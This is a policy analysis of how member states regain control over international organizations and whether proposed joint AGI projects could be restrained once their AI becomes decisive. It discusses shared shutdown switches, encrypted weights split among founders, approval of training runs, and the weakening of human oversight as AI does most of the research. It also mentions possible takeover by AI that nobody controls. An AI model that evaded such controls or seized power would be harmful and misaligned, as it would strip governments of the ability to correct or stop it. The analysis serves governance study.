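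I would put less weight on this result than on the one about founders. Taken literally, the model's estimate means that losing a powerful member makes an organization's death practically impossible the following year. An estimate that extreme usually appears when no organization in the data died in the year after such a loss, so there are no deaths to compare. The five deaths out of 51 (10%) are a better guide. That rate is well below the 26% for all organizations, but powerful states tend to belong to large, well-funded bodies that would probably have lasted anyway.

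The study tested founders and powerful states separately, so it can't show what happens when a powerful founder leaves, as when the United States left UNESCO.

### Do stronger organizations lose more members?

Organizations with more authority can do more things that members dislike. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild tested whether members are more likely to leave them. They distinguished pooled authority, where a majority can make decisions that bind everyone, from delegated authority, where an independent secretariat monitors members, settles disputes or enforces rules. Members were more than twice as likely to leave organizations with pooled authority as those without it, and almost four times as likely to leave organizations with the most delegated authority as those with none.

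Delegated authority had a strong effect in democracies and almost none in autocracies. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild say this is because elected governments must answer to voters for decisions they could not block. The effect was not measurable during the Cold War but was clear afterwards.

A 2024 study by Dijkstra and Ghassim found no consistent relationship between authority and withdrawals, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also report none. The disagreement probably comes from how each study measured authority. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild built their own rough index to cover hundreds of organizations. Dijkstra and Ghassim used three more detailed measures that cover between 34 and 150 organizations, and therefore fewer exits. The smaller samples could hide a real effect, but a rough index can also produce a false one.

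The dispute matters less in practice than it seems, because even if pooled authority doubles a member's chance of leaving in a given year, that chance rises only from about one in 860 to one in 430.

### Exit clauses as insurance

Studies of exits leave out the effect of having the right to leave. *Insuring the weak*, by Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, uses game theory to explain why founders who want an organization to last often include that right in its treaty.

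Suppose a small state gains 10 from joining an organization where larger members can outvote it, and would get 4 outside if it left lawfully. With an exit clause, the larger members can adopt policies that reduce its gain by up to 6 before it would leave. Without the clause, leaving would break the treaty and the state would lose another 7, so the larger members could adopt policies that reduce its gain by up to 13. That could leave the state with −3, so it would refuse to join. A veto would protect the full 10, but the larger members prefer an exit clause because it lets them gain something from later policies.

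In this model no state ever leaves, because the larger members take only as much as they can without driving the small state out. An exit clause that no state has used can therefore still restrain the organization. But how well it protects a state depends on how good that state's alternative to membership is. If the small state would get nothing outside, the larger members could take the whole 10.

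Treaties fit this account fairly well. Organizations that decide without unanimity had about four times the odds of including an exit clause, after allowing for differences in members' power and the organization's subject. The study looked at the treaties and not the bargaining over them, so it can't show that weak states demanded the clauses. There is more direct evidence from the European Union, whose future members in Eastern Europe successfully demanded a right to leave as protection against later policy changes. Britain, one of the EU's largest members, eventually used that right.

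### What the data cannot show

Some of the most effective threats probably never enter a dataset. If a secretariat drops a proposal after a private call from a large donor, nobody records a threat, an exit or a reform. Public threats are more likely to come from disputes that the two sides could not settle quietly, which makes threats look less effective than they are.

Another bias has the opposite effect, because governments tend to make threats where they expect to win and could leave without serious harm to themselves. Successes such as the one at the Postal Union therefore overstate what another state would get by making the same threat elsewhere.

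None of the organizations in these studies was stronger than its members. States that left UNIDO or the WHO lost a vote and some services, but kept their armies, economies and technology. The European Union comes closest to an exception, because the market Britain left was several times larger than its own. Public support for integration rose in several other member states as they watched Britain's difficult exit, and the EU neither reformed nor took on new powers in response. But the EU's strength in that dispute came from the economies of the remaining members, and its staff in Brussels could not have used it without them. There is no recorded exit from an organization that itself held power its members could not match.

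## Proposals for a joint AI project and the controls they give members, 2023–2026

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have drafted plans for a joint AI project, in which states would together own the body that develops or holds the most capable AI. Most of the plans aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can.

### Why some researchers want one project

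A company or government that fears falling behind its rivals has reason to cut corners on safety, whereas a project without rivals could pause without being overtaken. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* in 2026. In it, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues that the ability to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable once AI systems start to speed up their own development.

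Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argue in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that inspecting finished models isn't enough, because a system may become dangerous during training. They want one body to monitor training and be able to abort it.

If one government built AGI alone, its leaders might use it to dominate everyone else. MacAskill thinks shared ownership could prevent this by giving several governments a real say in the project.

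### What governments have agreed so far

No government has set up such a project. Almost two thirds of leaders mentioned AI at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, but they mostly proposed rules. Türkiye wanted a UN convention, and Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting. More than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, called on governments to explore whether the world needs a new AI institution.

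The United States and China agreed that month to hold regular talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both governments' texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide only for an exchange of views and a channel for reporting incidents. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

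Afterwards Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement included this. It also quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that the head of OpenAI described three possible outcomes for AI to his staff. In one, the main AI companies would merge their work into an international consortium that supplied models to its member countries. Altman reportedly called this the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but preferred an international inspectorate. Regroup Playbook notes that Hassabis had spent the summer urging Washington to lead on shared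 standards.

### MAGIC

MAGIC would be the only place in the world allowed to train AI using more than a set amount of computation. Its members would make their cloud-computing companies refuse larger training runs, and would stop selling advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ calculations per training run. MacAskill's draft treaty, a little over two years later, sets its limit at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher. The power to change this limit would be one of the most important in the project, and the MAGIC paper doesn't say who would have it.

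The computers would be at one highly secure site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, on a network cut off from the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for revealing secrets. The paper also considers a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which might produce better research but would be harder to secure.

Many countries would join the ban on outside training, but few would take part in the most advanced research. A typical member would therefore give up the right to build its own advanced AI and receive scientific results, such as new medicines, that had passed a safety check. Under the proposal, members would get very little control in return. The paper doesn't cover voting, cost sharing, ownership of the model weights (the files that contain a trained AI) or what would happen to a member that left, though its chip controls imply that the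 member would lose access to advanced chips.

A second text from 2023, *Taking control*, says that MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, and that work would go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe. That wording does not specify whether the American president's judgment would count for more than the Portuguese prime minister's.

Miotti has since shifted his emphasis, calling on governments in September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

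### "CERN for AI"

Other proposals use the name of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Each of CERN's member states has one vote in its council and contributes according to its national income. CERN publishes its results, so a country that leaves loses its vote and its access to the machines but can still use the research. An AI project that kept its model weights secret could not offer departing members the same access to its results.

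The most detailed European proposal comes from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels. *CERN for AI* proposes €30–35 billion over three years for computing, and would allow private money after screening the investors. It would gather the researchers in one place and put the computers in one to five separate centres.

CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes a board of member representatives and two independent expert boards, one to keep the work true to its mission and one to advise on scaling up and releasing models. Member countries would keep ultimate control. The first members would be the EU, its close neighbours in the European Economic Area, and trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. CFG's main recommendations don't set vote shares, name a holder for the model weights or give terms for leaving.

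Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who supports a joint AI project, concedes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and governments.

### Intelsat, where control was renegotiated on schedule

MacAskill and Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a less familiar precedent. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to build and own a global network of communications satellites. Members provided the capital, earned a return on it and held votes in proportion to their expected use of the network, which they estimated from telephone traffic.

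This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes at the start. Newcomers could never hold more than 17% in total, and the founders' shares shrank proportionally to make room. MacAskill and Hadshar say the American share could therefore never fall below 50.5%. But 83% of 60.1% is 49.9%, so one of the figures is probably slightly wrong.

On fourteen important matters, the Americans needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of those matters, including the budget and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement. European members could therefore delay these decisions but not block them for good.

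Comsat, a private company that the US government had created for the purpose, managed the system. The other members eventually took that role away without leaving the system or withholding money. The 1964 agreement was explicitly temporary and obliged the United States to call negotiations on a permanent one. The Europeans expected their technology to have improved by then, which would strengthen their position. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the American vote could not exceed 40% however much the United States used the network, and Comsat had to hand over management by 1979.

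Unlike governments at UNESCO or the UN, Intelsat's members had set a time for renegotiating their agreement before any dispute began. But this helped them because the American lead was shrinking. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that if American dominance in AI grew instead, Washington might be less willing to trade later influence for early control. They also point out that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites, since a Dutch company makes machines essential to advanced chip factories.

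### "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's 2026 proposal is a draft treaty based on this precedent. Its nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because they already share intelligence or are essential to the chip supply chain. Members would buy shares in the project, receive profits and vote according to their shares.

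The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries outside the project that obeyed its limits would share 10%. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries would vote.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model or setting the rules that govern its behaviour, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this as giving other countries influence over a small number of decisions while letting the United States run the project day to day.

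The allies' influence depends heavily on how the project counts votes. If it counts them against all shares, the founders together have 67%, barely over two thirds, so the United States needs nearly all the other founders' votes or some from outsiders. But if companies buy the whole 23% and the project leaves out their non-voting shares, the United States has 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, and meets the two-thirds test by itself. Only the requirement for six founders would then restrain it, and the draft treaty omits that requirement, although the accompanying proposal includes it.

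The project would set the limit on outside training, and the treaty's list of major decisions does not include it, so the United States could apparently change the limit alone too.

Members would pay in proportion to their shares. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so a 52% share would cost $520 billion, more than seven times the UN system's total income in 2024.

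Half of the computers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the computers down. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without six of the nine parts. MacAskill doubts that Washington would accept the shared switches. In a milder version, each founder would own a share of the chips and could destroy only its own.

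The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, though its terms would expire within five years of the project developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Its other provisions suggest that a departing member would lose its vote and its right to buy the best chips. If it kept to the training limit and attacked no member, it could still buy access to some models and receive a small share of the profits. If it started its own large training runs, the remaining members would exclude it from AI-related trade. The draft has no rule on whether it could keep its shares, its part of the encrypted weights or the data centres on its soil.

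### The same terms at existing organizations

The table sets the proposals beside Intelsat in its early years and three organizations whose members have tried to regain control.

| Body | Votes | Who pays | Where the computers or main assets are | Who holds the model weights or other key asset | What a leaving member keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Not stated | Members; shares not stated | One secure site in a neutral country | Not stated | Not stated; chip controls on outsiders |
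| CERN for AI (CFG) | Board of member states; shares not set | Governments and screened private investors | One to five centres | Not set | Not set |
| Intelsat for AGI | By shares; US 52% | Shareholders | Half in the US, half in other founding countries | Founders, in encrypted parts | Not stated |
| Intelsat, 1964–73 | By expected use; US 60.1% at first | Members, as investors | Satellites in orbit; ground stations in members' territory | Comsat managed the satellites | Its own ground stations |
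| UNESCO | One per country | Dues and voluntary gifts | Offices, mainly in Paris | No comparable asset | Its own schools and laboratories |
| IMF | Mostly by quota; US 16.49% | Members' quotas, plus borrowing | Accounts at members' central banks | The Fund, as claims on its members | Its subscription, less what it owes |
| WHO | One per country | Dues and mostly earmarked gifts | Offices, mainly in Geneva | No comparable asset | Its own health services |

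Unlike a state that leaves UNESCO or the WHO, a state that leaves a joint AI project would have agreed not to build the most advanced AI at home. Its position after leaving would depend on terms that two of the three proposals don't discuss and the third covers only indirectly.

### What the authors fear

The MAGIC paper discusses several weaknesses in its own plan. Better algorithms could make a limit on computing power obsolete, safe methods might progress slowly, and a wide membership would make secrets harder to keep. It doesn't consider that the consortium, or the state that hosts it, might abuse a worldwide monopoly.

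Forethought's proposal includes shared switches and divided model weights in case the United States seizes the data centres after the project has built AGI.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. The project's board would decide what the AI was trained to do. If AGI then improved itself quickly into superintelligence, the project might be able to disarm every other military power and stop anyone else from catching up. It could choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to. How likely this is depends on how fast and how far AI improves and how concentrated that progress is, which nobody currently knows, according to the note.

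The note's comparison of possible owners raises a problem for supporters of a joint project. A private company is the least likely to escape control, because its government begins with far more force and can take the company over. Other countries might still threaten to withhold chip-making equipment from a single government's project. A consortium that included those countries would face fewer such threats, so its safeguards would have to come mainly from members watching one another.

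For that reason Forethought recommends a project run by several democratic governments instead of one, under a temporary arrangement modelled on Intelsat. It also recommends fixed vote shares, since a country could otherwise gain votes by creating large numbers of digital citizens. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether anyone could enforce the members' commitments once one member had a decisive advantage. Forethought describes the series as work in progress that it doesn't currently plan to continue.

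### What critics say

The essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that the versions of a joint project that would make AI much safer, such as a pause combined with a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic. It favors an immediate treaty ban on the most dangerous uses and capabilities, followed by an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The essay assumes that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research.

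Supporters of a joint project can answer that inspectors would not stop the AI race. But MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI both need a limit on everyone else's training, and somebody would have to verify it. The joint project would therefore also need the inspectorate that critics propose as an alternative, or something close to it, which gives governments a reason to build the inspectorate first.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* opposes the monopoly itself, arguing that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. It calls for common safety standards among many developers. OpenAI would lose its independence in a merger, so one would expect it to take this position. But MacAskill also lists concentration of power and reduced innovation among the disadvantages of a joint project compared with regulated companies.

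*Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes a middle course, in which companies develop AGI under government rules and investors from many countries own the shares. It presents this as very imperfect but more practical than the prominent alternatives. A dissatisfied government could leave by selling its shares and get its money back, but the company would still have the AI.

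## Whether each tool would restrain a body with decisive AI

Governments have regained control of international organizations mostly by holding back money that the staff needed. An organization that sold access to powerful AI might not need their money. If its members couldn't get comparable AI anywhere else, they might also be afraid to leave.

### What each tool depends on

Withholding dues works against a body that depends on them. In July 2026 the UN's controller said that the regular budget would have no cash after August unless members paid more, Xinhua reported. China paid $641 million on 1 September and the United States paid $725 million on 15 September, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026). Together they made up about 40% of the year's budget.

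A ceiling on dues would do little to limit a project that also earns money from customers. Members could address this by requiring all sales income to go into an account that only the governing bodies could spend from. This would help against secretariat drift, because the staff could not spend sales income without permission. It would not help a member in dispute with the majority, because the majority would control the account and could use it to replace any dues that member withheld.

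Members could also cap the project's computing instead of its money. But a fixed computing cap would restrain the project less as algorithms improved, unlike a frozen budget, which buys less as prices rise. If algorithms became ten times as efficient in a year (an invented rate), the same cap would allow training that would have needed ten times as much computing a year earlier.

Earmarking gives a donor little control over an organization that has plenty of its own money. Suppose a member offers an AI project $2 billion for medical research on which the project already planned to spend $3 billion. The staff can take the grant and move $2 billion of the project's own money to something else. Earmarking also works better for work that divides into separate projects, such as vaccination campaigns. A general-purpose AI model is a single product, and the biggest decisions about it, such as which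 goals to train into it and when to start the next training run, affect every use. A member could pay for extra safety research, but its grant would not stop a training run.

Shareholder pressure works only if shareholders' votes bind the people doing the work. AI companies already raise enormous sums without giving investors that control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, describes one such arrangement at the maker of the Claude models. A company belonging to the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters but has no claim on profits. An independent trust elects most of the board, and strategic business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. A joint project could sell shares to investors on similar terms.

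Even if governments held all the votes, their decisions would have to reach the people who run the computers. The project that Forethought proposed in 2026 would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. A decision to pause would have to go from the board to the project's managers and on to a contractor's engineers. The American veto at the IMF works because quotas can't rise until members consent, but a training run needs nothing more from members once the chips and electricity are in place. A veto over training would therefore need a physical or cryptographic lock on the machines as well as a rule.

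### A threat that shrinks as income grows

Threatening to leave can restrain a body only if the body would lose something when the member left. Suppose a hypothetical joint AI project costs $100 billion a year and one member pays $25 billion of it. Before the project has anything to sell, it can replace only $5 billion of that money, so it would lose $20 billion a year if the member left. If the other members think there is an even chance that the member will leave over a policy, they should give up the policy if it is worth less than $10 billion a year to them.

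Once the project earns $80 billion a year from outside customers, its income covers the lost $25 billion three times over, so the threat has no financial force, however likely the other members think it is to be carried out. The result is the same if members reduce their payments as sales grow, because they would have to find only $20 billion between them, and the others could replace the dissatisfied member's $5 billion.

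AI companies already have sales on this scale. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $81 billion (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $16.96 billion (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026), nearly five times the UN's annual regular budget, which Hindustan Times puts at $3.45 billion. OpenAI's revenue for the quarter was $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

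Revenue has to cover costs before any of it is spare, though. Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter, so its sales covered a little under half its costs. The Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) says Anthropic made an adjusted profit of 15% of its revenue. Adjusted figures leave out some expenses, and on the ordinary measure Anthropic lost $567 million. The table applies these ratios to the invented project, assuming that members pay whatever sales don't cover.

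| Project's position | Sales | Members must find | A 25% member pays | Value of its threat, if others can replace $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to sell yet | $0 | $100 billion | $25 billion | $20 billion |
| Sales cover costs as at OpenAI | $48 billion | $52 billion | $13 billion | $8 billion |
| Sales of $80 billion | $80 billion | $20 billion | $5 billion | $0 |
| Sales cover costs as at Anthropic | Over $100 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |

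A member's threat to withhold funding weakens as the project's sales come closer to covering its costs. A project that ran at a heavy loss, as OpenAI does, would still need money from its members or someone else.

Investors might replace the money a member withdrew. The blogger thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. With reserves like that, the hypothetical project could replace a member's $25 billion a year for about five years without selling anything. Investors might be less generous to a project that a major government was abandoning.

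A notice period weakens the threat further. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $9 billion in 2025, a ninefold rise in less than a year. Suppose the joint project grew as fast, and a member gave a year's notice when sales stood at $9 billion. If members were still paying the full $100 billion, the project could use its sales to fill part of the gap the member would leave, with $11 billion left to find. By the time the member left, sales would cover the whole gap. At the ILO, the notice period gave other governments time to consider concessions, but here it would give the project time to replace the member's money.

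None of this requires AI that could overpower anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI reached these revenues while competing with each other.

### When leaving costs more than the drift

A threat to leave also fails if other members can see that leaving would hurt the member more than staying. Suppose the member pays the project $25 billion a year, loses another $15 billion a year because the project has drifted from what it wants, and gains $60 billion a year from access to the project's AI. Leaving would save it $40 billion and lose it $60 billion, so it would have no reason to go unless the drift cost it more than $35 billion. Other members can do the same arithmetic, so *p*, the chance they give to its leaving, would be close to zero.

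A state that left would lose the AI, while the remaining members would keep it. Leaving might not protect the state from the organization's drift either, because a body with decisive AI could affect countries outside it. In the treaty model where a small state gains 10 from membership and would have 4 outside, the larger members can take up to 6 before it leaves. If the organization could harm outsiders enough to turn that 4 into −5, the larger members could take up to 15, leaving the small state worse off than if the organization had never existed.

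To limit this harm, Forethought's draft treaty would have members promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of outside countries that kept to the treaty's training limits. This promise is much better than nothing while members fear one another, but if the project's AI were decisive, outsiders would have no way to enforce it.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much a customer's freedom to leave depends on rival suppliers. Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and told military contractors to cut ties with the company. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) puts the threatened Pentagon contract at up to $200 million, little more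 than a day of Anthropic's revenue by the third quarter. The company kept its restrictions and sued.

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). By June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). Officials still went on discussing possible sensitive uses of Anthropic's newer Mythos model, a point the judge noted when she ruled against the government in August, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

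The Pentagon lost little by leaving because it could buy similar AI from someone else. Members of a joint project would not have that alternative if they banned advanced training everywhere else.

### What the project would still need

Even a rich AI project would depend on people and the physical world. Members might put pressure on it through chips, electricity, police, staff and customers, though each form of pressure would eventually stop working.

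**Chips.** Anthropic told investors that most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity is in Taiwan, and that plants elsewhere may not reduce dependence on Taiwan much in the foreseeable future. Forethought lists refusing to sell chips or chip-making machines to the United States among the threats other countries could use to make Washington accept a joint project.

The threat to stop chip deliveries would be strongest before the countries signed the treaty. One benefit of the project for the United States would be a secure chip supply, possibly with a promise that the best chips would go only to the project. A government that made such a promise without keeping the right to stop deliveries would give up its best means of pressure. Taiwan, whose factories matter most, would not be a founding member.

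An embargo would also slow the project instead of stopping it. Suppose it has 10 million chips, buys 5 million a year and loses 2 million a year to wear. After a year without deliveries, it would have 8 million instead of 13 million. An embargo would fail once the installed chips were enough for the project's purposes, or its AI had found ways to do the same work with fewer.

**Police and electricity.** The state where the data centres stand can act much faster. SAN's *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after historic Trump administration order*, citing Axios, reports that in June 2026 American officials asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

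The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by turning both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It received the letter at 5:21 that afternoon and disabled the models that night. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

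A $200 million contract and a blacklisting had not changed Anthropic's policy on military use, but a legal order took two products off the market within hours. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic could sell its other models while it argued about these two, and it was preparing to go public. According to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*, the planned listing added to the pressure on the company.

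Only a state that hosts some of the project's computers can cut off their electricity. In Forethought's plan, the United States could remove half of the project's computing this way, while each of the eight other founders could remove about 6% on average.

The host could also lose its power over the project. Host governments usually agree that their police won't enter an international organization's premises without permission, so a joint project's treaty would need an explicit exception. A data centre with its own power plant and guards would be harder to turn off. The host's dependence on the project's AI would probably matter more. If its hospitals, banks and armed forces all ran on that AI, turning it off would hurt the host more than almost any drift would.

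**Staff.** Forethought also mentions that governments could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects. Engineers seem to care how their employer behaves. Semafor reported that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the people it wanted to hire.

Suppose a member's nationals do a quarter of the human research work on the project. If people do all the research, the project loses 25% of it when the member recalls them. If AI does 80% of the research, the project loses only 5%. The loss could be larger if the rest of the project had to wait for the remaining human tasks, such as approving a training run. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and a joint project would have the same incentive to replace human work.

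Members can also restrain a body through its human staff. Staff fear criminal penalties, and Lutnick's letter worked partly because Anthropic's managers could be prosecuted. Employees can refuse an order or tell a government that something is wrong, much as Indian villagers alerted Congress to the World Bank's failures on the Narmada. An AI system that replaced them would do either only if somebody had trained it to.

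**Customers.** A government could close its market to the project's products, another threat on Forethought's list. The project in the earlier example costs $100 billion, sells $80 billion of products and collects the rest from members. If the member that pays a quarter of the dues also buys a quarter of the output, leaving and closing its market would cost the project $25 billion. The other members can replace $5 billion, leaving a $20 billion shortfall, the same as before the project had anything to sell. The actual shortfall would be somewhat lower because the project would save the cost of serving those customers.

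Large fixed commitments make this threat stronger. By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, equal to eleven years of revenue at its latest rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. A joint project with similar contracts could not ignore a sudden fall in sales for long.

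Few states buy enough to restrain the body by acting alone. Smaller members would have to close their markets together, and do so before their companies became too dependent on the AI to give it up.

### Acting early

Members could try to use their powers before the project's AI becomes decisive, but each power would lose its force at a different time, and nobody could be sure in advance when. Withholding money would stop working once the project's sales nearly covered its costs, recalling staff once AI did most of the research, and using the police once the host could no longer manage without the project. A government that acted early would also have to act on weak evidence, and other members could reasonably say that nothing had gone wrong yet.

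Members could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on when to make decisions, as Intelsat's members did when they set a date for renegotiating its terms. They could require the project to get new permission for every training run above a certain size, or whenever AI's share of the research passed a certain level. Congress kept similar control over the World Bank by authorizing its money in stages.

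Forethought's draft treaty could put off negotiating permanent terms until five years after the project develops AGI. Waiting helped the Europeans at Intelsat, but a joint AI project might be most powerful in the years just after it develops AGI, when its members' other means of pressure would be weakest.

**Copies of the weights.** If every member held a copy of the finished model, a departing member would keep its access, which would make leaving much less frightening. But the copy would soon be outdated. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The departing member would also need its own data centres to run the copy, and it would have agreed not to train a successor. Nine copies would give thieves nine targets, which would weaken one of Forethought's reasons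 for a single project, that its model weights would be easier to protect.

**Divided keys.** If the weights were encrypted and the key divided as Forethought proposes, any four of the nine founders could block use of the model by refusing to unlock the weights. This works until the founders first unlock them. A computer has to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controls that computer might be able to copy the weights, and the founders could not take the copy back. Better hardware might prevent the copying.

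A government that controlled the chips, the data and the engineers could also train another model without using the locked one. Divided keys would delay such a government for as long as the training took.

**Joint approval.** Requiring several members to approve each large training run and each release seems the most promising option, because members would decide before the new capability exists. They would need a lock on the chips, since a contractor could ignore a vote. They would also need to understand what they were approving. If AI did most of the research, officials might have to rely on the project's own AI to explain the risks of the next version, which would make their approval a much weaker check.

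Members would also need to be able to say no without suffering for it. A member that expected an outside competitor to catch up would hesitate to block anything.

### When one member can use the tools and the others can't

These tools could also help one powerful member take over the project. Forethought's plan would give the United States 52% of the shares and of the costs, and the other eight founders 15% between them. If the project cost $100 billion a year, the United States would pay $52 billion and the other founders about $1.9 billion each on average. If the remaining members could replace $5 billion of lost funding, the United States could threaten to leave the project $47 billion short, while none of the other eight could cause a shortfall by itself.

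Sales would weaken the American threat as well. If the body earned $80 billion from customers, the United States would owe about $10 billion, and its threat would be worth about $5 billion. But half of the computers would still be on American territory, and American laws would bind any American contractor.

The June order shows how a host could use that position. If the United States issued the same order to a joint project's American contractor, the other members' engineers and officials would lose access. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official later told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to security concerns had led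 to the restrictions. Anthropic replied that the weakness officials had found was minor and that other companies' models could do the same things. Other governments had no part in settling that disagreement, even though their citizens had lost access.

During the Pentagon dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also proposed making Anthropic supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence. Days later, he declared the company a security risk.

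American courts provide some protection. The judge found in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and she permanently blocked the blacklisting. But she also accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, according to The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The government's attempt to blacklist Anthropic under a different rule is still before an appeals court. Her ruling rested partly on the company's right to free speech. A foreign government that had lost access to a joint project would need some other legal ground, and it would have to sue in the courts of the state it was complaining about.

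Forethought's shared switches and divided keys are meant to stop one member from taking control of the AI. A threat to use a switch is believable only if the government making it would rather lose the AI than see another member control it. A government might well prefer that in an emergency, but probably not in a dispute over prices or access. The switches would therefore deter an outright seizure better than a gradual takeover, in which one member gained more say over research, hiring and customers.

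Giving every founder a switch also lets any of nine governments stop the project, so an outside rival might try to corrupt or threaten the weakest of them. In the milder version, where each founder could destroy only its own chips, the United States could still keep the half located on its soil.

A member worried about capture still has to compare the joint project with the likely alternative. If that is a project run by the United States alone, the other founders would have no votes, keys or switches. Forethought makes this argument for joining. It is persuasive for a government that can't build its own AI, but less so for one that could still withhold something the United States needs, such as chip-making machines, and would have to promise not to in order to join.

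### Would any lead be decisive?

The financial tools would weaken even if no AI project ever gained decisive power, because the body can replace dues with income from sales. Members' fear of leaving and the danger of a permanent takeover depend much more on whether rivals could catch up.

Current competition suggests that they could. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the best commercial ones. It adds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long. Anthropic warned investors that the differences between advanced models might narrow. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists "not much" as one possible result of building AGI, because bottlenecks might slow progress and competitors might soon catch up. It also lists far more dramatic results,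 including a takeover by AI that nobody controls.

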